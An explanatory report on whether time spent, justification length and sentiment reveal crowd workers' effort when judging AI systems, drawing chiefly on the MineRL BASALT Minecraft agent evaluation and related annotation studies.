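# Time spent, justification length and sentiment as signs of effort when crowd workers judge AI behaviour

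## What crowd workers judge, and why their effort is hard to see

Developers of AI systems often pay people to judge how those systems behave. Many of these people are crowd workers, who do small tasks through an online platform. A typical task is to watch or read the output of two AI systems and answer which did better. Researchers often log how long each worker took and ask for a few sentences of explanation, and some use software to score how positive those sentences sound. They hope these records will show whether the worker took care. Any web form can collect the records at almost no cost, and they exist for every answer. It is much less clear how closely they track care, or how far care leads to correct answers.

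### Why people do the judging

A program can check whether a chess engine wins or a piece of code passes its tests, but it can't score some other tasks because nobody can write down in advance everything that would count as doing them well. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) call these tasks "fuzzy" in *BEDD*. Their data come from the 2022 MineRL BASALT evaluation, in which crowd workers compared agents that play the video game Minecraft on tasks such as making a waterfall and photographing it.

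Teaching is fuzzy in the same way. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that turn a topic and a description of a learner into a teaching video. With some 1,600 videos, the organisers could not show every one to students and measure what they learned, so they assessed the teaching instead. An AI model scored all the videos, and the field was cut from 77 teams to ten. Then 59 crowd workers made 246 comparisons, each between two videos on the same topic, choosing the one that would better help the described learner. The AI judge was good at eliminating weak entries, but its ranking of the ten finalists had almost no correlation with the crowd's (−0.17). A panel of teachers, school principals and professors, who saw only the top three systems, also ranked the crowd's favourite first.

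Choosing between two items in this way is called a pairwise comparison, and it is easy for a non-specialist. To give a video 3 out of 5 for its logic, a worker needs some idea of what a 2 and a 4 look like, and workers will differ in that idea. To judge which of two videos is clearer, they need only the videos themselves. Statistical models then turn the choices into a ranking. Lin and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which system A beats system B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)), where s_A and s_B are the two ratings. Their winner finished on 1670 and the runner-up on 1570, which gives a 64% chance that a worker prefers the winner. More than a third of the judgements between those two should therefore favour the runner-up, even if every worker is paying attention.

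*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a larger scale to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine writes an answer from the documents it finds. In the study, 420 workers compared 1,352 pairs of such answers, some written by people and some by a language model. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer is easier to follow and which covers more of the topic, for 47,320 judgements in total. The study also tested whether workers agree with each other more when they compare pairs than when they rate answers one at a time. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For pairwise judgements, alpha was 0.19 at first and 0.41 after the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter of the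 workers, as estimated by a statistical model. For answers rated one at a time, alpha was only 0.21 even after the same correction.

### The workers and their incentives

The workers in both of these studies came from Prolific. The BASALT workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in late 2005 and, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), closed on September 30, 2026. Kauffman, a former MTurk worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 people had once signed up. The work was meant to attract single parents, carers and people with disabilities, among others. Many people, including Kauffman, relied on it as a full-time job, although it typically paid badly.

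Researchers worry about effort because they commonly pay a fixed sum per task, so workers who hurry earn more per hour. Gienapp and colleagues paid $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, which took 25 minutes on average, or $13.20 an hour. A worker who finished in ten minutes, the shortest time they accepted, earned $33 an hour.

Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024), in *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*, treat effort as a choice in which a worker weighs quick money now against the risk of losing work later. In their account, a worker answers negligently until the researcher adds hidden gold items, which are questions whose right answers the researcher already knows. The worker then starts to answer with care, because a ban would outweigh the time saved. They also quote a real worker from an earlier interview study, who explained a poor score by saying, "I was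 in a rush." The estimates they collect of how common the problem is count suspected cases, so they depend on what the researchers could see. One research team threw out 51% of its workers on suspicion of malicious answers. Another, which had commissioned translations, suspected about 15% of its workers of sending in random or other low-quality text and a further 10% of pasting in the output of Google Translate.

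### Signal, effort and quality

Researchers can see effort signals, which are records of how a worker made a judgement that researchers take as a sign of care. Three such signals are common. Judging time is the time between opening a judgement and submitting it. Justification length is the amount of free text the worker writes to explain the choice. Sentiment is how positive, neutral or negative software rates that text. Effort is what the worker actually did, such as watching both videos to the end or going back to check whether the animal pen had a gate, and quality is how good the resulting answer is.

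Judging time, effort and correctness need not go together. A worker might open a comparison of two Minecraft videos, go to answer the door, come back twelve minutes later, glance at the last frame of each and click "left". The log would show a long judging time, though the worker made almost no effort. The answer may well be right, since the last frame can be enough to show that one agent built a house and the other fell down a hole. Another worker, who plays Minecraft every evening, might watch for forty seconds, see one agent make a mistake that cannot be undone, and click "right". If a careless judgement is one that a worker gives without examining the item enough to answer it, only the first worker was careless, but the logged times would suggest that the second was.

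Low effort is also hard to distinguish from lack of knowledge once the ratings are in. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 assistant responses. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was low, with an alpha of 0.32. Where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the AI, and they suggested that the workers perhaps knew too little about the subject or spent too little time on each task. The disagreement is consistent with both explanations, but the remedies differ. Workers who lack knowledge need training or replacing, while workers who spend too little time may need only better pay.

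### What counts as a good judgement

Quality needs a yardstick too, and there are four in common use.

The most direct sign of effort is agreement with a known answer. But most comparisons of AI agents have no known answer, so a researcher who wants gold items has to build them, for example by pairing a skilled human player with an agent that presses random keys. Such an item catches workers who are not looking at all, but it is a poor test of whether they look closely enough to tell two mediocre agents apart.

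Comparing workers' judgments with experts' works on harder items, as long as the experts agree with each other. In the teaching contest, the experts' rankings agreed only moderately (0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). Gienapp and colleagues found that for about a fifth of their pairs, the five workers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of these pairs as experts, and their agreement was also low, with an average alpha of 0.03. The two answers in such a pair were probably too alike. Experts chose the neutral option more often, while crowd workers tended to pick a side anyway, which is enough to make a crowd look more divided than it is.

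Agreement with other workers is easy to check because it requires no outside authority, but workers can all make the same mistake. The last measure is whether the same worker gives the same answer later. This detects guessing but not a firm and mistaken rule, such as always preferring the agent that moves faster. A worker who clicks "left" every time will also look perfectly consistent unless the researcher swaps the sides.

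When crowd workers judge matters of taste, there may be no right answer to check their choices against. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people on Prolific talk to two chatbots at once and choose between them. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second and tenth for the same age groups. It would be odd to call either age group wrong. The results also depended on the question, with participants declaring a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Care still matters in judgments of taste, because someone who skimmed both conversations has no preference worth reporting, but there is no answer key that would reveal the skimming.

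### A simple model of effort

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) sets out a small model that separates effort from skill. Each item has two possible answers, and the researcher doesn't know which is true. For each item, a worker chooses either no effort or full effort, and only full effort is a burden to the worker. With no effort, the worker is right with probability 1/2. With full effort, worker *i* is right with probability p_i, which is at least 1/2 and differs between workers. The researcher sees the answers but not the effort or, in general, p_i.

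Suppose a regular Minecraft player with p_i = 0.9 and a newcomer with p_i = 0.65 each judge 40 pairs with full effort. On average, the regular player gets 36 right and the newcomer 26. A second regular player, also with p_i = 0.9, examines only 15 of the pairs and guesses at the other 25. This player's expected score is 15 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5 = 26, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them from the newcomer who examined every pair.

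Chance also affects the result more when the test is short. With ten gold items and a pass mark of seven, someone tossing a coin passes 17% of the time, and the diligent newcomer fails 49% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh are sceptical of gold items for a different reason. They argue that checking enough answers to make effort worth a worker's while would waste a great deal of work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh propose paying workers for agreeing with each other, with a correction for what they call blind agreement, such as when two workers always click "left" without looking. They pay a worker for agreeing with a colleague on an item only to the extent that this exceeds the agreement expected from the two workers' habits on other items. Two workers who always click "left" agree 100% of the time, but that is also the rate expected from their habits, so they earn nothing. Suppose instead that the two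 true answers are equally common and that workers err independently. Two diligent experts who are each right 90% of the time then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with the 50% expected from their habits, a surplus of 32 percentage points. Two equally diligent newcomers who are each right 65% of the time agree on 54.5%, a surplus of 4.5 points. The scheme gives everyone a reason to try, as intended, but the surplus is a poor measure of effort because the newcomers earn a seventh of what the experts earn for the same diligence.

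Two of the model's simplifying assumptions matter in practice. The first is that effortless answers are right half the time. If the better agent is on the left in 70% of pairs, a worker who always clicks "left" is right 70% of the time and beats the diligent newcomer, which is a good reason to shuffle the sides. A "draw" button also changes the baseline. The second assumption, which Dasgupta and Ghosh state explicitly, is that a true answer exists, so their model does not cover judgements of pure taste.

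### What else moves the signals

Workers' skill affects the signs of effort as well as accuracy, and other factors also make those signs harder to interpret. Judging time rises with the length of the videos or texts and the difficulty of the pair, whatever the worker's attitude, and falls as the worker gets to know the task. Interruptions add time when the worker isn't judging. The design of the form matters too. Lin and colleagues' page accepted an answer only after both videos had played in full, so a worker who didn't watch them would still have logged a plausible time.

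The length of a justification depends on whether the worker has a keyboard or a phone, writes easily in the language of the task, or tends to be terse. Workers may write more in a large text box than in a small one, and a required minimum encourages them to write only that much. In the teaching contest the minimum was eight characters, which "left one" satisfies. Difficulty can make justifications longer or shorter. When two agents perform similarly, a careful worker may have a lot to explain or very little to point to, and when one agent has obviously failed, four words may be a complete explanation.

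Of the three signs, sentiment is the most weakly related to effort, because it depends so much on what the agents did. A worker who watches two agents blunder about for three minutes will probably write something negative, and one who watches a good house go up will write something positive, even if both watch with equal care. The wording of the question also affects sentiment. For example, asking workers why the winner was better invites praise.

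## Collecting judgements and their effort signals: the Minecraft BASALT evaluation

The BASALT evaluation was the last stage of a contest in which teams built Minecraft agents for tasks described only in words. Between November 2022 and January 2023 the organisers paid MTurk workers to compare videos of the agents, and they later published the answers. The agents are now out of date and MTurk has closed, but the evaluation is still a useful example because the organisers reported judging time, justification length and sentiment for the same judgements, and described how they collected them.

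### Choosing the videos

Each of the four tasks had a time limit: three minutes to find a cave, five to make a waterfall and take a picture of it, five to build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, and twelve to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. As Milani and colleagues describe in *BEDD*, the workers compared 17 players: the agents of thirteen teams, a simple agent that the organisers had trained to imitate people, an agent that acted at random, and two of the researchers.

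Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed. The organisers ran all the agents on the same seeds and only paired videos that shared one, so a worker never had to compare an agent that started beside a cave with one that started in the middle of a plain. But there were only about eleven seeds per task, and the most active worker, who supplied about a tenth of all the judgements (roughly 300), would have seen each world around seven times. By then the worker may well have known the worlds and could have judged faster for that reason, without making less effort.

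The ranking came from TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimate of its skill, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for how uncertain that estimate is. (Elo, which the teaching contest used, has only the first.) A win raises an agent's μ and lowers its opponent's. The change is larger if the result was a surprise or if σ is still large. Leaving draws aside, agent A beats agent B with probability

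Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is how much an agent's performance varies from one match to the next. If the two estimates are equal, the probability is 50% and the result is as hard to predict as it can be.

The organisers' software used these numbers to pick whichever pair would reduce the uncertainty most. The idea goes back to the first BASALT contest. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to choose the most informative matches until the ranking was reasonably stable. This saves money, because repeatedly comparing a human expert with a random agent adds little information. But a wrong answer on such a lopsided pair would reveal a careless worker, and this method tends to make those pairs rare. The judging times and draw rates also describe only pairs that the software selected, which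 were probably harder than those in a random sample.

### The form

A worker who accepted the job on MTurk went to a page run by AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, where software picked one of the four tasks at random. The worker read the task description, could view examples of good performances with comments on why they were good, and watched two videos side by side.

Workers answered the specific questions first. Some asked about facts, such as whether each player had made a waterfall. Others asked for a comparison, such as which player had chosen the better location, and allowed "draw" or "not applicable" as an answer. They then said which player was better overall (left, right or draw) and justified the choice in at least 100 characters.

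| Task | Agent's time limit | Specific questions | Valid judgements | Overall answer "draw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 minutes | 8 | 722 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 5 minutes | 6 | 682 | 31% |
| Build an animal pen | 5 minutes | 10 | 914 | 44% |
| Build a village house | 12 minutes | 8 | 731 | 44% |

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues wanted the specific questions so that a team with a low score could see why its agent had lost. The answers can also help check the workers. If a worker says that the player on the left moved better, took the better picture and was the only one to make a waterfall, but then picks the player on the right overall, something has probably gone wrong.

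The drawback is that answers to the specific questions already cover part of what a justification would contain. On the animal pen task, a worker has already answered questions about the fence, the gate, the number of animals and the distance to the nearest house, and may feel there is little left to say. Milani and colleagues suggest this as a reason justifications for that task were slightly shorter than for the others. The questions may also influence the overall choice. A worker who would not have noticed a few stray blocks beside a house will look for them after a question about unnecessary blocks.

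The 100-character minimum creates a different problem, because workers with little to say and workers who can't be bothered both end up writing just over 100 characters. "The right player never found the cave" has 37 characters, so the form required another 63. The data therefore contain no very short texts, which would have been the most suspicious. The minimum did ensure that every judgement came with enough text for a person to read, and it prevented workers from clicking through the form without typing.

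### Screening and pay

The job was open only to MTurk workers who had completed at least 10,000 tasks and had at least 99% of their work accepted by earlier customers. They also had to score at least 65% on a short quiz about Minecraft.

That pass mark was easier to reach than it sounds, because the organisers scored each tick box separately and counted a box rightly left empty as correct. One question showed a creature and offered the names Creeper, Beeper, Leaper and Reaper. Someone who ticked only "Reaper" had the wrong answer but still got two of the four boxes right. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The quiz should still have kept out people who had never played the game, but in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model this raises skill, not effort. The acceptance rate is more directly related to effort, but customers who never check the work also accept careless work.

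Screening also limits what these data can show about effort signals. The workers who passed were probably more alike than MTurk workers in general. Even if judging time predicted almost nothing among them, it might still identify careless workers in an unscreened pool, where effort varies more.

The organisers paid $3.75 per judgement, expecting each to take 15 minutes, for an hourly rate of $15. Workers took only about a third of the expected time on average, so they earned close to $44 an hour. The whole exercise cost $14,849, or $4.87 per judgement kept. The bonuses the organisers paid went to workers who had helped find faults in the form.

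Besides rewarding speed, the flat rate paid careful workers much less per hour on some tasks than on others. If both agents used all their time, two cave videos last six minutes and two house videos last 24. A worker who watched both videos in full, one after the other and at normal speed, would earn $37.50 an hour for the caves and $9.38 for the houses, not counting time spent writing. Many videos were shorter, and a worker could play both at once, but the temptation to skip ahead was clearly greatest on the task with the most to watch.

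### Removing judgements

The organisers received 3,466 judgements and removed 417 (12%), leaving 3,049 valid judgements by 65 workers. According to Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, they decided what to remove by checking the justifications for duplicates and irrelevant text. *BEDD* gives another example of what they objected to, a worker who submits the same answer for every task. The public data include all the responses and an anonymous list of the workers whose responses fell short, so other researchers can apply a different rule. If the organisers excluded everything from those workers, as the list suggests, they may have removed some sound judgements along with the careless ones.

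Milani and colleagues write that asking for justifications "helped substantially" with this filtering, and they recommend it to anyone who runs a similar contest. This is plausible, because without the text they would have had little evidence beyond clicks and times, and a pasted paragraph about something else is hard to explain as a genuine attempt. But they do not report whether the 417 judgements were wrong more often than the rest, or whether keeping them would have changed the ranking. The 12% is therefore the share of judgements that failed this check, and the share that workers gave carelessly could be higher or lower.

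It could be higher because a vague text passes. In one example justification printed in *BEDD*, a worker wrote that the left player had met all the requirements while the right one "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The text has 111 characters and may be accurate, but it mentions no fence or animal and would fit any pair on any of the four tasks in which one player failed. A worker who had only glanced at the last few seconds could have written it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone who carefully watches ten pairs of agents walk in circles may paste the same sentence ten times because the same thing happened each time.

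The organisers also guarded against bad judgements by collecting many of them. Averaging many judgements reduces random error, which differs from worker to worker, but not error that many workers make in the same direction. Shah and colleagues recognised this when they planned the 2021 contest. They expected human judgements to vary a great deal and meant to overcome that with enough matches. They did not regard bias as a major problem, because entrants were competing for the judges' approval, whatever it depended on, but they added that in a real application someone would have to check that the judgements track what matters. Effort signals would not help with that check, since a diligent worker can share a mistaken preference with everyone else.

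The cancelling also works less well than the total number of judgements suggests, because they came from few people. About ten workers supplied more than 100 each, together at least a third of the total. Milani and colleagues take it as a sign of healthy diversity that nobody gave more than a tenth of the answers. That may be good enough for the ranking, but relying on so few people is a weakness in a study of effort signals, because 300 justifications by one naturally wordy person are closer to one observation of wordiness than to 300.

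### Draws

Workers answered "draw" in 1,135 of the 3,049 judgements, or 37%. Milani and colleagues report 80% for the 2021 contest and welcome the fall, because a draw separates two agents less clearly than a win. They also note that they changed the workforce between the two contests, which might explain the difference.

The 2021 judges were a small group of hired contractors. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) thank eight people by name for providing the comparisons. Crowd workers may be more reluctant than contractors to press the draw button, just as Gienapp and colleagues' workers were more reluctant than experts. For example, a worker worried about having work rejected might avoid "draw" because it looks lazy.

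The agents had also changed. In 2021, all the agents received roughly similar scores on the house task, but entrants in 2022 could start from a model that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos and that could already move around and explore. The 2022 ranking also included two human experts and a random agent, which were not on the 2021 leaderboard and are easy to tell apart from most opponents. Any of these changes could have lowered the draw rate even if the workers were no more careful than the contractors.

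A low draw rate is not good in itself either, because a worker who chooses between left and right at random never answers "draw". On these tasks a draw was often a sensible answer. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored several of the 2022 agents against fixed criteria in eleven worlds per task. The agents from UniTeam, which had come second in the contest, and KAIROS, another team, never succeeded at the pen or the house, so a worker who compared their attempts at a pen was comparing two failures.

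But failure can't fully explain the draws, because the same two agents also scored zero on the waterfall, where workers declared a draw in only 31% of judgements. Perhaps one failed agent had climbed the mountain while the other was stuck at the bottom. On the overall question, each worker had to decide whether that made it "better". The same draw response could therefore mean that both players succeeded, that both failed, that the worker couldn't tell them apart or that the worker hadn't looked. The organisers treated draws as uninformative and collected extra judgements for the pen and the house, where they were most common.

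### What the organisers analysed, and later use of the data

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues report average judging time for each task, and the length and sentiment of the justifications for each task and for six of the players. They do not test any of these three measures against correctness. These averages can show that workers wrote a little more about one agent than about another, but not whether the workers who wrote more were right more often. The organisers also collected no demographic information, so we cannot tell from the data whether a worker who wrote little was careless or just not very comfortable in English.

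The judgements are free to download under an open licence, but no published study appears to have taken the analysis further. The contest is still used as a benchmark. Ryu and colleagues tested a new agent on all four tasks in October 2026 and found that every agent that relies on learned behaviour alone still fails the pen and house tasks. They scored agents by fixed criteria instead of human judgement and did not use the workers' votes, times or justifications. An agent passes their waterfall test if it places the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view. The task description also requires the waterfall to be beautiful, but this does not affect the score.

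## Reading the time spent on a judgement

Skill, difficulty and interruptions all affect judging time, so a short or long time can have several causes. Better measurement removes some of this ambiguity. Resolving the rest requires an estimate of how long the particular worker should have taken on that pair.

### Platform time and on-task time

MTurk measured the time spent on a task from when a worker accepted it to when they submitted it. Workers often accepted several tasks at once and left them open in browser tabs until they got to them. If a worker accepted five tasks together and spent four minutes on each, one after another, MTurk would record 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 minutes, an average of 12 minutes per task instead of 4.

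Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, compared the times MTurk recorded for three tasks with the time workers spent on task. A script in the task page logged the time, to the millisecond, of every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and switch to another window.

| Task | Submissions | Average on-task time | Average gap from MTurk's time | Gap as a share of on-task time |
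|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | 1 min 13 s | 21.1 s | 29% |
| Write tags for four images | 114 | 2 min 32 s | 27.1 s | 18% |
| Read a passage and answer nine questions | 63 | 6 min 3 s | 37.4 s | 10% |

The gap grew more slowly than task length, so it distorted the shortest task most. It also varied between workers. In the noun task, a few workers accepted a task and then left it for a long time, which raises the average a lot but barely changes the median.

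In the reading task, submissions with a larger gap had slightly more errors, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.075). If the relation is real, extra time on the platform's clock went with worse work, and a researcher who took long times as a sign of care would have been wrong. Rzeszotarski and Kittur also used the gap, along with clicks and keystrokes, in models that predict errors.

The BASALT times could contain a gap of this kind. Workers accepted the job on MTurk and answered on AIcrowd's page, so the time could be measured on either site. Milani and colleagues define their figure as the time an evaluator took to complete a single evaluation, which could describe either measurement.

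A page can record on-task time by running a clock only while it is at the front of the screen. For example, a worker accepts a task at 14:00, opens the page at 14:10, watches for three minutes, reads email in another tab until 14:20, and then returns for two minutes to answer. The platform records 22 minutes and a page clock that doesn't pause records 12, but the on-task time is 5 minutes.

Many scripts also pause the timer after a period without mouse or keyboard activity. This works for forms but not for video, because someone watching closely may not touch the mouse for five minutes. For video tasks, the script should count time as on-task whenever a video is playing in a visible page.

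Rzeszotarski and Kittur could not always measure on-task time accurately. Some browsers never reported a switch to another window, and 15 of their first 200 noun submissions arrived with no log, so a missing log is poor evidence of carelessness. Even when measured accurately, on-task time is only an upper limit on attention, since a worker can look at a phone while the video plays.

### A lower limit from the material

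Without knowing anything about the workers, researchers can often work out the least time a task could take by adding up the time needed to watch or read the material, answer the questions and type the justification.

Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Testers*, planned their timing around the length of the material. Workers on Prolific listened to pairs of recorded calls, in which a program posing as a customer spoke to a company's voice assistant, and chose the better one on a series of questions. After a pilot, the researchers allowed about twice the total length of the audio, and the median times in the full study bore this out. (Three of the five authors worked for Evalion, whose product came first in the comparison, but that has little bearing on how long it takes to listen to a call.)

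Twice the audio length is a good basis for pay, but it would be a bad cut-off, because if the median worker takes that long, half of the workers take less. The study also accepted answers only after the worker had played at least 80% of each recording, which sets the lower limit. For two calls of three minutes each, the pay allowance is 12 minutes, and nobody who listens at normal speed can finish in under 4.8 minutes.

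Like the rule in the teaching contest, this forced playback gives even careless workers a plausible time. If the page instead lets workers skip and records which parts they played, the researcher can see who skipped.

The BASALT form let workers skip, so the time spent on it has two lower limits. One is the time needed to fill in the form. Justifications averaged about 5.4 characters per word, counting spaces, so the 100-character minimum is about 18 words. A fast typist, at 80 words a minute, needs 14 seconds to write them. Reading and answering seven to eleven questions takes perhaps another 15 to 20 seconds. A judgement that took less than half a minute almost certainly contains pasted text or answers to questions the worker did not read.

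The other limit is the time it takes to watch both videos. A worker could play them side by side, so watching two full-length, 12-minute house videos takes at least 12 minutes at normal speed. Anyone who finished sooner did not see everything, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because a mistake early in a video can settle the comparison.

### The BASALT times

The organisers expected a judgement to take 15 minutes, and on average it took about 5. *BEDD* gives the mean for each task with an error value, which it labels a standard error:

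| Task | Valid judgements | Mean time (s) | Reported "standard error" (s) | Standard error if that value is a standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 300.5 | 271.1 | 10.1 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 295.9 | 271.0 | 10.4 |
| Build an animal pen | 914 | 319.5 | 255.5 | 8.5 |
| Build a village house | 731 | 375.4 | 315.2 | 11.7 |

The label is almost certainly wrong. A standard deviation measures how much individual times vary, while a standard error estimates how far their average is likely to be from the average of a very large number of judgements. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of judgements. For the cave, a standard deviation of 271 seconds gives a standard error of 271 / √722, or about 10 seconds.

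If 271 seconds were the standard error, the standard deviation would be 271 × √722 seconds, or about two hours, around a mean of five minutes. Because times cannot be negative, a spread that large would require a single judgement to account for at least 49 of the 60 hours workers spent on the cave task. Something similar would have to be true of the other three tasks. By contrast, the same paper's errors for justification length are the right size for standard errors, at 3.8 characters on a mean of 210.

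Milani and colleagues conclude from the large values that times varied a great deal between judgements, which is correct if the values are standard deviations. The four averages are still precise enough to compare, although a reader who believed the label would think otherwise. Judgements of houses took on average 75 seconds longer than judgements of caves, nearly five times the standard error of that difference (about 15 seconds). The averages for the other three tasks are too close together to separate. These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the judgements came from only 65 workers, each with their own pace.

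There is also a smaller discrepancy in the overall average. Milani and colleagues report 5.12 minutes per judgement, but their totals of 273.7 hours and 3,049 judgements work out to 5.4 minutes each. Using the higher figure only lowers the hourly pay from about $44 to $42. The lower figure may cover all 3,466 judgements, including the 417 that the organisers later removed. If so, the removed judgements took about 3.2 minutes on average, which would fit the idea that they were hasty, but *BEDD* does not confirm that the lower figure includes them.

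Workers took only 25% longer to judge house videos than cave videos, although the time limit for the house task was four times that for the cave task. The people the organisers paid to demonstrate the tasks took one minute on average to find a cave and 6.5 minutes to build a house. Workers spent an average of 6.3 minutes judging two house videos, including all the questions and the writing, which is less than the average length of one house demonstration.

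Many workers must have skipped through the house videos or played them at high speed, unless most of the agents' videos were much shorter than the demonstrations. The public data link each judgement to the two videos the worker saw, so anyone can check this by looking up the videos' lengths and calculating the lower limit for each judgement.

### Why a slow judgement may be a hard one

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology of how people choose between two options, treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, with a threshold at +a for the right answer and one at −a for the wrong answer. Evidence moves it towards the right answer at an average rate v, while noise pushes it up and down at random. The person answers when the tally reaches either threshold.

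The rate v is high if the difference between the options is plain or the person is skilled. The threshold a stands for caution, since someone who sets it high waits for more evidence. If the noise has a variance of 1 per minute, the chance of a right answer and the average decision time in minutes are

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and T = (a / v) × tanh(av).

Take a cautious worker with a = 1.5 and a hasty one with a = 0.75, and give each an easy pair (v = 1) and a hard one (v = 0.25):

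| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious worker | 81 s, right 95% of the time | 129 s, right 68% of the time |
| Hasty worker | 29 s, right 82% of the time | 33 s, right 59% of the time |

The cautious worker is slower than the hasty worker and more often right, on both the easy pair and the hard pair. But each worker is also slower on the hard pair and more often wrong. A researcher who pools all four kinds of judgement may therefore find no relation between time and accuracy. The correlation across the four averages is only 0.05, although caution and difficulty both have large effects. A 60-second minimum would discard the hasty worker's answers to the easy pair (82% right) and keep the cautious worker's answers to the hard pair (68% right).

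The model was built for choices that take a second or two and fits video comparisons only loosely. A worker can gather evidence only as fast as the video shows it, and can pause, go back or look for something in particular. Estimating a and v from the BASALT times would therefore be a mistake. The two opposite effects should still be present, however, especially as BASALT's software tended to select hard pairs.

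### What happens when workers set their own pace

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied people choosing between chatbot responses and found the pattern that difficulty would produce. In the study, 300 Prolific workers read a prompt and two responses and chose the more helpful one. Each worker judged ten pairs, and three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The page blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see which words each worker uncovered, in what order and for how long.

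Workers who disagreed about a pair of responses had read more slowly than workers who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. The difference is statistically clear but small, about six seconds for two responses of average length, which is far too little to identify a bad judgement.

Workers who agreed were more likely to return to a part of the text after leaving it, while those who disagreed were more likely to loop back and forth between the two responses. De Langis and colleagues interpret the looping as indecision. A single return may be a final check, since 74% of those who re-read anything finished on the response they went on to choose. Both habits add to judging time, so the total combines behaviour linked to agreement with behaviour linked to disagreement.

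Skimming made no visible difference to agreement, as workers lingered on 58% of the words when they agreed and 57% when they disagreed. They tended to skip the ends of responses, especially of the one they rejected. A minimum time for judging text would therefore be much too strict if it assumed that workers read every word.

The researchers excluded the 1.9% of judgements in which the worker had uncovered less than a tenth of the text, so these results leave out the judgements most likely to have been careless. The results also measure agreement, which falls on hard pairs even when everyone takes care.

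Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found no relation between how fast annotators worked and whether they agreed. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. The researchers measured speed as the gap between one logged submission and the next. The gaps were almost the same for tweets on which all three students agreed, two agreed or none did.

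Over the project, the students sped up and agreement fell, but at different times. The median gap fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

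Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that speed and quality evolve independently. Their study covered only three people, so the conclusion applies to those three more than to workers in general. These three also earned an hourly rate, so unlike most crowd workers they had no financial reason to hurry.

The three students also agreed more often when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 in the 901 cases where all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same moment share a similar level of energy and a similar reading of borderline cases. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In crowd work, this is a reason to compare timestamps between workers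 as well as among each worker's own labels, since several accounts that give the same answers within seconds of one another may belong to one person.

Practice also shortens the time workers spend on a judgement. In May 2020, 100 MTurk workers each judged the truth of eight statements about COVID-19. They spent considerably longer on the early statements than on the late ones, but their answers agreed with those of professional fact-checkers about equally well at the start (0.61, where 1 is a perfect match) and at the end (0.62). They had apparently learned to do the task faster. A fixed minimum time would have excluded mainly the later judgements, which were no worse. BASALT's busiest workers gave far more than eight judgements each, so practice could have shortened their times much more.

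### Setting the time instead of observing it

In all these cases the workers chose their own pace, so difficulty, skill and diligence affected both the time and the answer. A researcher can avoid this by giving workers a series of gold items under different time limits, in random order, and disabling the answer buttons when time runs out. Plotting the share of wrong answers at each limit gives an error-time curve.

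For small tasks such as labelling an image, the curve of errors against time limit is usually S-shaped. Nearly everyone fails when the limit is too short to take in the item. With longer limits, errors fall steeply, then level off once extra time stops helping. Because the limits are assigned at random, the extra time causes the fall in errors, not slower workers being more conscientious.

The time on the curve at which errors drop to 10% is a fair estimate of how long the task needs. The area under the curve, in seconds, measures how demanding the task is, so researchers can use it to compare form designs. Both can be better guides than ordinary working time, since people without a time limit often take longer than they need. If there are no gold items, the researcher can ask the same question again later without a limit and count how often the two answers match.

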